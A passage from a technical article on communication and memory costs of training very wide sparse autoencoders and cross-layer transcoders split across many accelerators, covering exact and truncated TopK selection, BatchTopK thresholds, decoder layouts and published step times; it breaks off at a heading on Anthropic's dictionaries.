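Suppose k = 2, and one accelerator has the pre-activations 5, 4 and 3 while another has 2, 1 and 0.4. The token should keep 5 and 4, which are both on the first accelerator. If each accelerator kept its own largest value, the token would keep 5 and 2. A quota of k/T latents on each of T shards needs no communication, but it is a different sparsity rule from keeping the top k overall. If a token's 32 largest latents fell at random on eight shards, a quota of four per shard would miss about 18% of them.

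The most direct exact method is to all-gather all n pre-activations so that every accelerator can rank the full list. This undoes much of the benefit of splitting the latents. For the dictionary of 2^20 latents and a batch of 4,096 tokens, every accelerator would again hold 16 GiB of pre-activations. For 16 million latents and the 131,072-token batches that Gao and colleagues used, they would take 7.6 TiB.

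### Why each shard's own top k is enough

Each accelerator can instead send only its own k largest values, with their positions. The accelerators gather these T × k candidates and keep the k largest. The result is always the same as ranking all n latents.

To prove this, we break ties by position, so that no two latents have the same rank. Any latent among the k largest overall has at most k − 1 latents ranked above it, and so at most k − 1 on its own shard. It is therefore among that shard's k largest, and its accelerator sends it. The gathered list thus contains all k latents that TopK should keep, and they are the k largest in the list because they outrank every other latent in the dictionary.

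A shorter fixed list can't guarantee this, because all k latents may be on one shard, as in the example above.

Software for running language models uses the same method with k = 1. It picks the next token by comparing scores for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and these scores may be split across accelerators. In vLLM's *logits processor*, each accelerator finds its highest local score, and the accelerators gather only these scores and their positions, or 2T numbers per token.

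The memory needed for the candidates grows with T, the number of accelerators the dictionary is split across. With k = 32, each token has 256 candidates when T = 8 and 16,384 when T = 512. At 8 bytes per candidate (4 for the value and 4 for the position), 16,384 candidates take 128 KiB, so a batch of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB. For a dictionary of 16 million latents, this is slightly more than the 15.3 GiB that each accelerator's own pre-activations take.

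TopK ranks the latents for each token separately, so the accelerators can gather candidates for 4,096 tokens at a time instead of holding them all at once. The candidates for one such block take 0.5 GiB. Working in blocks doesn't change the total traffic, but the accelerators can exchange candidates for one block while encoding the next.

The reconstruction all-reduce is a useful comparison. Using ring algorithms for both exchanges, 8-byte candidates and 4-byte reconstructions, the ratio of selection traffic to reconstruction traffic is

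Tk / d.

For Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304) with k = 32 and eight shards, exact selection sends 0.11 times as much data as the reconstruction. With 512 shards, it sends 7.1 times as much. Exact selection therefore adds little communication within one machine, but can account for most of it when hundreds of accelerators share a dictionary.

### Sending values without positions

The positions are unnecessary if the decoder is split in the same way as the encoder, because each accelerator then only has to select which of its own latents to keep. To do this, it needs one number per token, the kth largest value overall. The accelerators can gather the candidates' values to find this threshold. Each then keeps its own latents whose pre-activations are at least that large. In the example, the gathered values are 5, 4, 2 and 1, so the threshold is 4. The first accelerator keeps two latents and the second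 keeps none.

This halves the traffic, from 16 to 8 GiB per batch with 512 shards. Gao and colleagues point out that, without an encoder bias, TopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each token so that exactly k latents are active. The shards exchange the selection traffic to find that threshold.

Keeping every value at or above the threshold can select more than k latents when values tie. If three latents equal the threshold and only one place is left, it selects k + 2. Ties are especially likely with 16-bit values, because many pre-activations round to the same number. Every accelerator has the same gathered list and can identify the shard each value came from, so all of them can fill the remaining places in order of shard number without another exchange.

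Most of the remaining traffic comes from having every accelerator rank every token. With 512 shards, the accelerators could instead divide this work, each finding the thresholds for 256 of the 131,072 tokens. Every accelerator would send its 32 largest values for a token only to the accelerator responsible for that token, and an all-gather would then distribute the finished thresholds. Each accelerator would send about 16.5 MiB instead of 8 GiB. However, each would have to send a separate 32 KiB message to every other accelerator, so fixed delays could take up much of the time. Even a fairly inefficient exchange might still be faster than sending 8 GiB.

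### OpenAI's truncated all-gather

Gao and colleagues added an all-gather to the forward pass to find the overall top k. To reduce the overhead, they "truncate to a capacity factor of 2 per shard." The term is also used in mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. In those models, a capacity factor caps the number of tokens each subnetwork can receive at a multiple of its even share.

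For a dictionary split over T shards, a shard's even share most naturally means k/T of a token's active latents, so each shard sends about 2k/T candidates. The combined list then has about 2k candidates, however many shards there are. With k = 32 and T = 8, each shard sends eight values instead of 32. With one or two shards, the limit per shard is at least k, so the method is exact.

The table shows roughly how much data each accelerator would send per batch, for 16 million latents, k = 32 and 131,072 tokens. At T = 512, the estimate for truncated lists uses one candidate per shard.

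| Each shard's contribution | T = 8 | T = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| All pre-activations | 7.6 TiB | 7.6 TiB |
| Top 32, values and positions | 256 MiB | 16 GiB |
| Top 32, values only | 128 MiB | 8 GiB |
| Truncated list, values and positions | 64 MiB | 512 MiB |
| Truncated list, values only | 32 MiB | 256 MiB |

At T = 512, sending the exact list with positions would take about 172 ms over a 100 GB/s link. Each accelerator's encoder multiplication would take only about 18 ms, assuming Gemma 2 2B's d and the speed of the GB300 GPUs in the earlier examples, so an exact all-gather would have been unattractive at this scale. Truncating the list to one candidate per shard would reduce the transfer to about 5 ms.

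But the natural reading doesn't work for small k at T = 512, the number of shards OpenAI reports for its largest dictionary. With k = 32, the formula gives 2 × 32 / 512 = 0.125 candidates per shard, and it reaches one only at k = 256. A shard can't send a fraction of a candidate, and if it sends none, its latents can't be selected.

The limit may instead apply to the whole batch. Each shard could then send 2Bk/T candidates, or 16,384 in this example, with several for some tokens and none for others. This would be closer to how mixture-of-experts models use such a limit, and the limit would be well above one. However, each shard would need a rule for choosing which tokens' candidates to send, and would need to label each candidate with its token. It's also possible that fewer than 512 accelerators take part in each selection.

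The paper's description of the all-gather doesn't specify the value of k for the 512-way run, any rounding rule, or whether the limit applies per token or per batch. It also leaves out whether the accelerators exchange positions, how often a shard has too many candidates, and what the code does when that happens.

Gao and colleagues say that further improvements are possible but would require changes to NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. NCCL's standard all-gather takes the same number of entries from every accelerator, which is probably why they used a fixed limit instead of letting each shard send only as many candidates as it needed to.

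### How often a shard overflows

A truncated list is exact unless some shard holds more of the token's top k than it can send. With k = 32 and T = 8, the limit is eight. If the 32 latents fall at random, the number on one shard follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.87. The probability that it exceeds eight is

P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(32, i) (1/8)^i (7/8)^(32−i), summed from i = 9 to 32,

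which is 1.4%. With eight shards, about 11% of tokens have at least one overflow. Most of these lose only one or two latents, so the list leaves out an average of 0.16 of each token's 32 latents, or 0.5%.

The same calculation for other settings gives very different results:

| Shards T | k | Limit per shard | Tokens with an overflow | Share of top k missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 11% | 0.5% |
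| 8 | 256 | 64 | under 0.0001% | negligible |
| 512 | 32 | 1 (rounded up from 0.125) | 63% | 3% |
| 512 | 256 | 1 | almost all | 21% |

A capacity factor of 2 works well when a shard's even share is large, because random variation is then small compared with the share, but it works badly when the share is below one. At T = 512 and k = 256, the limit is one latent per shard, and the list would leave out about a fifth of the latents that TopK should keep. This is another reason to doubt that OpenAI's 512-way run used a per-token limit across all 512 shards, unless k was small or this loss was acceptable.

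The effect of an overflow depends on what the accelerators do with the list. Suppose one of the token's 32 largest latents ranks ninth on its shard, so the accelerator doesn't send it. If the accelerators keep only latents from the list, the 33rd-largest latent will usually take its place. The token still has 32 active latents, but one is wrong. The missing latent doesn't contribute to the reconstruction and gets no gradient from the main loss for that token.

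If the accelerators use the list only to find a threshold, the error is milder. The list's 32nd-largest value is slightly too low, because a larger one is missing. Each accelerator compares this value with all its own pre-activations, including those it didn't send, so it still keeps the latent that didn't fit. The token gets all of its true top 32 latents and at least one extra. This is probably better for learning, but the code must handle a varying number of active latents.

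The accelerators can also detect a possible overflow. If every shard has at least one candidate that isn't selected, no unsent latent could have been selected either, so the result is exact. If all eight of a shard's candidates are selected, it may have a ninth latent that belongs in the top 32. The accelerators could then exchange longer lists only for the affected tokens. With k = 32 and T = 8, about 30% of tokens would need this second exchange, since a shard with exactly eight of the top 32 would also trigger it.

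Random placement is a reasonable starting assumption, because a latent's position in the dictionary has no meaning when training begins. But some latents become active much more often than others, and they stay on the same shard throughout training. A shard with many common latents would overflow more often than calculated, and its weaker latents would repeatedly be left out. Running the finished dictionary with exact TopK would also select slightly different latents than training did.

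### One threshold for a whole batch

BatchTopK uses a single threshold to select the B × k largest values in the batch. As when one GPU selects block by block, it is enough to gather the B × k largest values from each shard. The threshold is the (B × k)th largest of the gathered values. The worst-case traffic is therefore the same as for exact TopK, which is 8 GiB of values in the 512-shard example.

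Truncation is much safer in this case because random differences between tokens average out. With k = 32, B = 131,072 and T = 512, a shard's even share is 8,192 values. If active latents fell independently at random, the standard deviation would be only about 90, so a shard would almost never reach a limit of 16,384. The main risk is very common latents, because a latent active on more than 12.5% of tokens would exceed its shard's limit by itself.

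The accelerators can also find the threshold by bisection, without sending any candidates. Each accelerator counts how many of its values exceed a trial threshold, and an all-reduce adds the T counts. If the total is above B × k, the threshold is too low, and if it is below, the threshold is too high. Each round halves the range of possible thresholds.

In the earlier example with two tokens, four latents and k = 2, BatchTopK should keep four of the values 5, 4, 3, 0.5, 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.1. A trial threshold of 2.5 leaves three values, which is one too few. A threshold of 1.25 leaves four, so the search can stop. The accelerators exchange only counts, so it doesn't matter which accelerator holds which value.

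Positive 32-bit floating-point numbers keep their order when their bits are read as integers, so a binary search can find the exact threshold in 31 rounds. Each round sends only a few bytes, but it adds a fixed delay and another pass over the local values. Counting values in 256 ranges per round reduces the search to four rounds, each with an all-reduce of about 2 KiB. Each accelerator can also shorten these passes by first discarding all but its B × k largest local values.

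Counting also lets BatchTopK select from the full batch under data parallelism, where each replica would otherwise select only from its own tokens. If the accelerators add their counts over the whole D × T grid, they all get the threshold for the full batch, with very little extra traffic. Ordinary TopK needs no exchange between replicas, because all of a token's pre-activations are within one row of the grid.

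Bisection would also work for ordinary TopK, with a separate count for each token. For 131,072 tokens, each accelerator would send about 31 MiB over 31 rounds of 4-byte counts, whatever k and T are. That is far less than the 8 GiB needed to gather exact values over 512 shards. But the rounds have to run one after another, and with a small batch their delays could outweigh the time saved by sending less data.

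Starting from a good guess, such as the previous batch's threshold, would reduce the number of rounds. Training could even use an estimated threshold without correcting it. *Near-Optimal Sparse Allreduce for Distributed Deep Learning* (2022) does something similar for data-parallel workers that exchange only the largest entries of their gradients. Its method, Ok-Topk, selects these entries with an estimated threshold to avoid the computation that exact selection requires, and reached an accuracy similar to that of exchanging full gradients. This is only indirect evidence that an estimated threshold would work for dictionaries, where the average number of active latents could drift away from k between corrections.

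After training, BatchTopK no longer needs this exchange, because every shard can store the fixed inference threshold and apply it by itself.

JumpReLU needs no communication between accelerators to select the active latents, even during training, because each accelerator holds the thresholds of its own latents. This is an advantage over TopK when a dictionary is split over hundreds of accelerators, although training must still control how many latents are active.

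### Selecting among dead latents

The extra loss that Gao and colleagues use against dead latents requires a second selection. For each token, the loss uses the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error left by the main reconstruction. Each accelerator has a record of which of its own latents are dead, so it can exclude the live ones before ranking.

Exact selection works as before, but k_aux is usually much larger than k. With k_aux = 512 and 131,072 tokens, gathering values alone would take 2 GiB across eight shards and 128 GiB across 512. Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two close to d/2, so by the ratio above, exact selection with positions would send roughly T/2 times as much data as one reconstruction all-reduce. They report that the extra loss adds about 10% to the computation, but give no separate figure for its communication.

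They also don't say whether the truncated all-gather applies to this selection. If it does, a per-token capacity factor of 2 would allow 128 candidates per shard at T = 8, and overflows would be extremely rare. At T = 512 it would allow only two per shard, and the list would miss about 10% of the intended latents if they were distributed randomly across shards.

Missing some of the top k_aux dead latents probably matters less than missing latents in the main selection. The auxiliary loss gives dead latents a useful gradient, and another dead latent with a slightly smaller pre-activation can serve nearly as well. The loss also has a small weight, typically 1/32. Selecting k_aux/T dead latents on each shard might therefore be good enough, and would require no communication between shards for the selection. It would slightly change which dead latents receive a gradient, and a shard with too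 few dead latents would leave part of its quota unused.

When the whole dictionary has at most k_aux dead latents, each accelerator can use all of its own without ranking them. This won't happen often in a very wide dictionary. Even the 7% of latents that were dead in OpenAI's largest dictionary amounted to about 1.1 million.

### Selection in Llamascopium

Llamascopium supports TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU on dictionaries split by latent. Its encoder chooses the active latents by applying a separately built sparsity rule to the distributed array of pre-activations. OpenMOSS passes the grid of accelerators to the code that builds this rule. The encoder doesn't determine how the rule compares values from different shards, so the rule could use either a gathered list or counting.

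By default, the library multiplies each pre-activation by the length of its decoder vector before selection and divides the result by the same length afterwards. Otherwise, it could pass over a latent with a small value but a long decoder vector and select one that contributes less to the reconstruction. Each accelerator can do this scaling before exchanging data with the others. The scaling has no effect when every decoder vector has length 1.

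For the dead-latent loss, Llamascopium applies the same sparsity rule a second time, with k temporarily set to k_aux or the number of dead latents, whichever is smaller. It keeps the latents that aren't dead in the array but sets their pre-activations to zero. If fewer than k dead latents have positive values, a TopK threshold can therefore fall to zero and tie with nearly every latent in the dictionary. Keeping all these ties wouldn't change the reconstruction, because zeros add nothing to it. But storing them would eliminate the memory savings of a sparse implementation, so such an implementation has to drop the zeros or limit the number of ties it keeps.

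For cross-layer transcoders, the library also has versions of TopK and BatchTopK that pool the latents of all L layers. These versions select L times as many latents, so each shard must send up to L times as many candidates per token for an exact result. The reconstruction also covers L layers, so the ratio of selection traffic to reconstruction traffic is still Tk/d.

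## Sending only the active latents between accelerators

When accelerators split both the encoder and the decoder by latent, each one produces a partial reconstruction of full length. The all-reduce sums B × d numbers, although only k latents contributed to each token. The accelerators could send each other those k latents instead, but each accelerator would then need a piece of every latent's decoder vector, which means splitting the decoder along d.

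Each of T accelerators then holds complete encoder vectors for n/T latents and d/T entries of each of the n decoder vectors. With 2^20 latents on Gemma 2 2B and eight accelerators, each holds 131,072 encoder vectors of length 2,304 and 1,048,576 decoder slices of length 288. The weights, gradients and moments still take 9 GiB per accelerator.

### One training step

Each accelerator encodes the whole batch with its own encoder vectors, and together they find each token's top k latents. Each then sends the indices and values of its selected latents to all the others. With the full list of active latents, every accelerator can compute its own slice of the reconstruction completely, without summing partial results across accelerators.

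The earlier example had x = (3, 2) and two active latents, each with a value of 2, whose decoder vectors were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). In the new layout, the first accelerator holds the first entry of each decoder vector, 1 and 0.6, and the second accelerator holds the second entries, 0 and 0.8. After the exchange, the first computes 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 and the second computes 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Concatenating these results gives the same reconstruction as before, (3.2, 1.6).

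The errors are 0.2 on the first accelerator and −0.4 on the second. Each accelerator can compute the gradient for its own decoder entries from the latents' values and its own error. The encoder gradient requires one more exchange. It depends on the dot product of the decoder vector with the error, and no accelerator has all the entries of either. For the second latent, the first accelerator contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second contributes 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32. The sum is −0.2, as before. The accelerator that holds this latent's encoder vector multiplies −0.2 by x to get the encoder gradient.

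This second exchange computes one sum for each active latent on each token, or B × k in total. Under TopK, inactive latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the accelerators can leave them out.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) used a similar layout in *Memory Layers at Scale*. Memory layers are parts of a language model that look up a few vectors in a very large trained table. The researchers split the vectors along their length, gathered the selected indices on every GPU, and had each GPU add up its own slices. They then needed another exchange to reassemble each token's slices, because the next layer takes complete vectors as input. A dictionary can skip that exchange because its squared error is a sum over vector entries.

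### Decoder norms

When the decoder is split along d, no accelerator can compute a decoder vector's length alone, because each has only some of the vector's entries. Each accelerator sums the squares of its own entries, and the accelerators combine these sums before taking the square root. For 2^20 latents, the sums take 4 MiB in 32-bit precision, which is more than the 3.1 MiB of indices and values for a batch of 4,096 tokens with k = 100.

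Keeping every decoder vector at length 1 during training requires these sums after each update. Removing the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder vector requires another n dot products, and so another 4 MiB.

Zhuo and colleagues need the norms for a different reason. They multiply each pre-activation by the norm of the latent's decoder vector before ranking, so the GPU that encodes a latent must have the full norm before selection begins. Their pseudocode omits the step that combines the norms. This step should add little overhead, since the norms change only when the weights do, and one exchange per update is enough for all four of their micro-batches.

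### ByteDance's measurements

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance Seed, published step times for a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers and d = 4,096. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to the outputs of its own layer and every later layer. With 32,768 latents per layer, this transcoder has about 94 billion parameters, 95% of them in the decoder. It keeps 360 latents per token, chosen from all layers together, for an average of k = 10 per layer. The step times are for 128 GPUs and 8,192 tokens.

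| Decoder split | Decoding routine | Whole step | Computation and memory access | Communication | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By latent | Dense multiplication | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.0 |
| Along d | Dense multiplication | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 1.9 |
| Along d | Gather vectors, then add | 0.436 s | 0.334 s | 0.102 s | 2.4 |
| Along d | Combined lookup and sum | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 2.9 |

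The first two rows both use dense multiplication, so the difference between them comes from the layout. Changing the layout accounts for 0.473 of the 0.670 seconds saved, a speedup of 1.86 times. Replacing dense multiplication with the best sparse routine saves the other 0.197 seconds, a further speedup of 1.55 times.

About three quarters of the layout's gain is in the computation column, although both layouts perform the same number of multiplications. The likely reason is memory traffic. Under the latent split, every GPU holds a full-width reconstruction for all 36 layers, which it reads and rewrites as each layer's latents add their contributions. At this size, that moves about 45 billion numbers per decoding pass. Splitting the decoder over 128 GPUs leaves each with only 32 entries per layer. The dense routine loses part of the saving because it expands the active latents into arrays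 that are mostly zeros, but Zhuo and colleagues calculate that the decoder's total memory traffic still falls by a factor of 2.2. Elsewhere they attribute the gain to each GPU reading only its share of the decoder weights, but that is equally true of the latent split.

By the paper's formulas, sparse decoding cuts the multiplications in a step by a factor of about 56, but computation time fell by only 38%. Most of the remaining time probably goes to moving data. Berges and colleagues likewise expected memory bandwidth to be the only limit on their lookup-and-sum operation. Their routine reached 3 TB/s on an H100, close to the chip's specified 3.35 TB/s, while PyTorch's version reached less than 0.4 TB/s.

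Zhuo and colleagues didn't time a sparse routine with the latent split, so a project that already decodes sparsely might speed up by less than a factor of 1.86 with this layout.

### Why communication fell by less than the data

With the latent split, the GPUs sum 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 output values for each token. The new layout sends 360 index-value pairs, or 720 numbers, which is 205 times fewer. In practice, Zhuo and colleagues send four numbers per active latent (its value, token, position and layer), about 100 times fewer than the number of output values.

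Communication time fell by a factor of only 2.2 with the dense routine and 3.0 with the fastest sparse one. One reason is that the GPUs still have to find the top 360 latents. Each GPU submits its own 360 best candidates, so if all 128 GPUs share one copy of the transcoder, they gather 46,080 scores per token, 64 times the 720 numbers in the final pairs. Both layouts need this step, and a selection method that gathers fewer scores would now reduce traffic more than a more compact list of active latents would. Fixed delays and GPUs waiting for one another may also have limited the reduction in communication time. Waiting could also explain why communication took less time with the fastest routine than with the other two, although all three exchange the same data.

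The timings also apply only to the later part of training. Zhuo and colleagues start with 3,600 active latents per token and reduce the number to 360 over roughly the first quarter of the run. At the start, 128 GPUs would gather 460,800 candidate scores per token, over three times the number of output values, so the speedup is probably smaller then.

### The same calculation for one layer

For a single-layer autoencoder with d = 2,304 and k = 100, the new layout replaces 2,304 output values with 100 pairs, or 200 numbers. That is 11.5 times fewer numbers, compared with 205 times fewer for the transcoder.

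The transcoder's outputs and active latents both grow with the number of layers, so the number of layers doesn't explain this difference. Per layer, the transcoder replaces 4,096 values with only 10 pairs. But the layers do give the transcoder 64 times as many output values per token as the autoencoder, so removing the all-reduce of those values saves much more time.

For 2^20 latents and 4,096 tokens on eight GPUs, that all-reduce would take about 0.07 ms over NVLink at the speeds assumed earlier, while the encoder's forward multiplication takes 2.3 ms. Eliminating the all-reduce would save at most 3% of their combined time. A single-layer decoder also has little memory traffic to save, because it doesn't keep adding to the outputs of 36 layers. The gain could be larger over slower links. In the test on four A40 GPUs described earlier, splitting the decoder along d increased throughput by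 about 20%.

The advantage also shrinks as k grows. With ring algorithms, each accelerator sends about 2d numbers per token to sum the reconstruction. In the new layout, it sends about 2k numbers for the indices and values and another 2k to sum the gradients. The two layouts send the same amount at k = d/2, or 1,152 in this example. k is normally far below that, but Gao and colleagues set k_aux, the number of dead latents in their extra loss, close to d/2. Sending those dead latents would take about as much traffic as summing the second reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues avoid the problem by using only 360 dead latents per token for the whole transcoder.

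Very large T also makes poor use of memory bandwidth for a single layer, because each accelerator reads many tiny fragments. Splitting a decoder vector of length 2,304 over 512 accelerators leaves only four or five entries on each, and every accelerator must read one of these fragments for every active latent in the batch. A cross-layer transcoder can store a latent's slices for all its output layers next to each other, which makes the fragments longer. Even with 128 GPUs, each GPU holds 36 × 32 = 1,152 consecutive numbers for a latent in the first layer.

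### Advice from the 2025 training notes

ByteDance's design follows notes published in 2025 by Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

They recommend splitting the decoder along d only if the code produces a sparse list of latents before the accelerators communicate. Otherwise the accelerators would exchange all n latent values per token, including zeros, instead of d output values. For n = 2^20 and d = 2,304, that is 455 times as many values. Code that keeps latents in dense arrays should split both the encoder and the decoder by latent.

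EleutherAI's library for cross-layer transcoders uses the split along d. It also splits the target outputs along d, since each GPU compares only its own slice with the target. An autoencoder can't save much by splitting its target, because the target is also the input and every encoder shard needs the complete vector.

In the A40 test with the decoder split along d, a faster, specialized TopK routine further raised the speed from 47.8% to 53.8% of the theoretical maximum, a gain of about 13%. Groupmax, which divides the latents into groups and keeps the largest in each, reached 65.3%, but it is a different sparsity rule and may produce a different dictionary.

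Lindsey and colleagues compared several sparse decoding routines on about a million tokens with 128 active latents each. Meta's version of the combined lookup and sum took 0.84 seconds for the forward pass, compared with 1.87 for PyTorch's. But for most uses they recommend PyTorch's sparse multiplication in the CSR format, which took 0.87 seconds and allows the number of active latents to differ between tokens.

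Saving memory can also speed up communication, because a smaller transcoder fits on fewer machines, so the links between its GPUs are faster. Lindsey and colleagues found that 16-bit parameters worked well, but that training became unstable unless Adam's moments stayed in 32 bits and stochastic rounding was on. This is stricter than the Goodfire tests on single-layer dictionaries suggest, though Lindsey and colleagues also report that 8-bit moments worked in some cases. They had some success dropping Adam's first moment, which halves the optimizer state, but were still evaluating this.

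### How CLT-Forge divides the work

CLT-Forge, the library by Draye and colleagues, uses the simpler layout, which splits both the encoder and the decoder by latent and does one sum at the end of the forward pass. It also supports plain data parallelism and FSDP, but Draye and colleagues consider FSDP a poor fit for cross-layer transcoders and expect it to run out of memory at larger scales.

Summing the outputs is easier at the size Draye and colleagues trained. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and d = 2,048, which gives 32,768 output values per token, less than a quarter of the number in ByteDance's transcoder. They used micro-batches of 1,024 tokens for this model, so the outputs for one micro-batch take 134 MB in 32-bit precision. They advise training on a single machine with several GPUs, where the links are fast.

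For sparse decoding, CLT-Forge uses PyTorch's combined lookup and sum. Its default activation function, JumpReLU, can leave many latents active early in training, so the library starts with dense multiplication, monitors the average number of active latents, and switches once sparse decoding becomes faster. In tests with d = 2,048, sparse decoding became faster at about 20 active latents when each layer had 8 times as many latents as dimensions, and at about 100 when it had 32 times as many. The Llama transcoder, which has the 32-fold ratio, fell below 100 active latents a third of the way through training.

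The library documented in *Cross-Layer Coding* also splits both the encoder and decoder by latent. It can reduce memory further by sharing decoders between layers, which leaves 12 decoder matrices instead of 78 for the smallest GPT-2 model. Sharing doesn't reduce the amount of data in the final sum, because the transcoder still has to predict every layer's output.

### Fixed and varying numbers of active latents

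TopK makes the exchange easier because a batch always has B × k active latents, so the code can reserve lists of that length before the step begins. The number on each accelerator still varies, but Zhuo and colleagues combine the contributions with an all-reduce over full-length lists. This works if each accelerator writes its latents into its own part of the list and leaves zeros elsewhere, so that adding the lists joins them.

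With JumpReLU, the total number of active latents changes from batch to batch. The accelerators must either exchange counts first and resize their lists, or reserve extra space and have a rule for when it runs out. A reserve based on the intended sparsity can be too small. Zhuo and colleagues trained a JumpReLU transcoder with a target of 360 active latents per token, but it ended with an average of 452.

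Training JumpReLU's thresholds also adds traffic, because the approximate gradient used to adjust them depends on latents just below their thresholds as well as on active ones. With the decoder split along d, the accelerators would have to exchange these inactive latents too, or leave them out and change the threshold updates.

BatchTopK keeps B × k active latents across a batch of B tokens, and the number per token can vary. The lists exchanged between accelerators can therefore have a fixed length, but the decoding routine needs either padding or a record of where each token's latents begin.

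The Google DeepMind contributors to the notes by Lindsey and colleagues went further and selected the same number of latents on every shard. They kept the decoder split by latent, so each shard could decode its own selected latents without receiving those from other shards. The drawback is that latents on different shards no longer compete with each other to be selected. They had not yet determined whether this harmed their transcoders enough to outweigh the gain in speed.

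## The layouts reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each trained dictionaries with a million or more latents, but some have published much more detail than others about how they did it. Google DeepMind names its chips and gives a rule for dividing the work among them. OpenAI gives the number of shards for its largest run but doesn't name the hardware. Anthropic, which trained the widest dictionary of the three, doesn't give the hardware or the number of shards.

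### OpenAI's 16 million latents

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues reported training a dictionary with 16 million latents, their largest, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. They didn't have enough compute to train it to convergence. In their other GPT-4 runs, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, a dictionary 16 times as wide would need about six times as many tokens and 16 times as much computation per token, or about 97 times as much computation in total.

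OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's activation width, so any memory estimate depends on a guess. If d is 8,192 and 16 million means 2^24, the dictionary has 2^38 parameters, or about 275 billion. In 32-bit precision, the weights, gradient and moments take 4 TiB, which is 8 GiB on each of 512 shards. The averaged copy of the weights raises this to 5 TiB, or 10 GiB per shard. If the width is 16,384 instead, these figures double.

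A batch of 131,072 tokens adds 8 TiB of pre-activations regardless of d, or 16 GiB per shard. With the five parameter-sized arrays, the total is 13 TiB, enough to fill about 170 H100s. If OpenAI's GPUs had as much memory as H100s, it probably used 512 shards partly for speed, or because its code kept several arrays as large as the pre-activations.

Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales. Much of that factor can come from sparsity. A dense training step has six multiplications of size B × n × d. The encoder and decoder each need one in the forward pass, and the other four compute gradients for the decoder, the latents, the encoder, and the bias that the autoencoder subtracts from its input. Sparse kernels replace the decoder's forward multiplication and the first three gradient multiplications. For the bias gradient,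 the code sums the pre-activation gradients over the batch before multiplying, so it multiplies the encoder by one vector instead of 131,072. Only the encoder's forward multiplication stays dense, so the theoretical limit is a sixfold saving.

OpenAI also stores each GPU's part of the decoder transposed to make the sparse kernels fast. Sparse decoding needs complete vectors for a few latents, and a GPU reads neighboring numbers in memory together. In the usual d × n order, consecutive entries of one decoder vector would be 32,768 positions apart on each of 512 shards. Transposing the matrix puts them next to each other.

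The rest of the tenfold difference may come from the truncated all-gather, from kernels that combine several operations, and from overlapping transfers with computation. Gao and colleagues do not report the step times needed to separate these contributions.

### What "512-way sharding" leaves open

The phrase most naturally means that 512 GPUs each held a different slice of the latents. But Gao and colleagues say their general method combines data parallelism with tensor sharding, and they mention overlapping the encoder's data-parallel communication with other work, so at least some of their runs had several replicas. Given their description, the 16-million-latent run could also have split 512 GPUs into a grid of replicas and shards, or used several complete sets of 512 shards.

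The table compares some ways to arrange 512 GPUs, using the assumed d of 8,192. Parameter memory includes the averaged copy. The token data are the inputs, reconstructions and errors, and every total includes 16 GiB of pre-activations. The last two columns show how much data each GPU sends per step with ring algorithms. They include the second reconstruction for the dead-latent loss but not the top-k selection.

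| Grid (D × T) | Parameter memory | Token data | Total memory | Reconstruction traffic | Gradient traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 512 | 10 GiB | 12 GiB | 38 GiB | 16 GiB | 0 |
| 2 × 256 | 20 GiB | 6 GiB | 42 GiB | 8 GiB | 4 GiB |
| 4 × 128 | 40 GiB | 3 GiB | 59 GiB | 4 GiB | 12 GiB |
| 8 × 64 | 80 GiB | 1.5 GiB | 97.5 GiB | 2 GiB | 28 GiB |

The 2 × 256 grid sends the least data, 12 GiB in total, and needs only 4 GiB more memory than the pure tensor split. It sends the least because the batch is large. With 4,096 tokens, the reconstruction traffic would fall to 0.5 GiB for the 1 × 512 grid and 0.25 GiB for the 2 × 256 grid, but the 2 × 256 grid would still send 4 GiB of gradients. The ranking doesn't depend on the guess about GPT-4's d, since d affects both kinds of traffic equally. The memory totals do depend on that guess, and with it the 8 × 64 grid doesn't fit on 80 GB GPUs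 unless the replicas also shard their moments.

The simplest reading is still that OpenAI used a 1 × 512 layout. A grid would make the truncated all-gather easier to understand, because each row would have fewer than 512 shards, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI used one.

### Batch size as a choice about parallelism

Gao and colleagues report that earlier dictionary work tended to use batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. They don't give a separate batch size for the 16-million-latent run, but at their usual 131,072 tokens per batch, 40 billion tokens would take about 305,000 updates, compared with 9.8 million at 4,096 tokens per batch.

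In each update, Adam reads 16 bytes and writes 12 for every parameter, regardless of the number of tokens. With the assumed d and 512 shards, each GPU moves about 15 GB per update, which takes 4.5 ms at an H100's memory speed of 3.35 TB/s. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, its share of the encoder's forward multiplication would take 5.5 ms for 4,096 tokens, so the update would take almost as long as the largest calculation. For 131,072 tokens, the multiplication would take 176 ms, and the update would add little to the total time.

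Over the whole run, Adam's memory traffic would take about 23 minutes with the large batch and 12 hours with the small one. The encoder's forward multiplication would take 15 hours in both cases. Each millisecond of fixed communication delay per step would add 5 minutes to the large-batch run and 2.7 hours to the small-batch run.

A large batch helps data parallelism more than tensor parallelism. Both spread their fixed overhead over more tokens, but data parallelism also spreads the gradient all-reduce. OpenAI's emphasis on large batches is therefore weak evidence that its runs relied partly on data parallelism.

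It's less clear whether the large batch reduced quality. Gao and colleagues found that batch size hardly affects the final loss, but they tested this on converged dictionaries for the small model GPT-2. The 16-million-latent dictionary had not converged when training ended, so the result may not apply to it.

### Anthropic's three dictionaries

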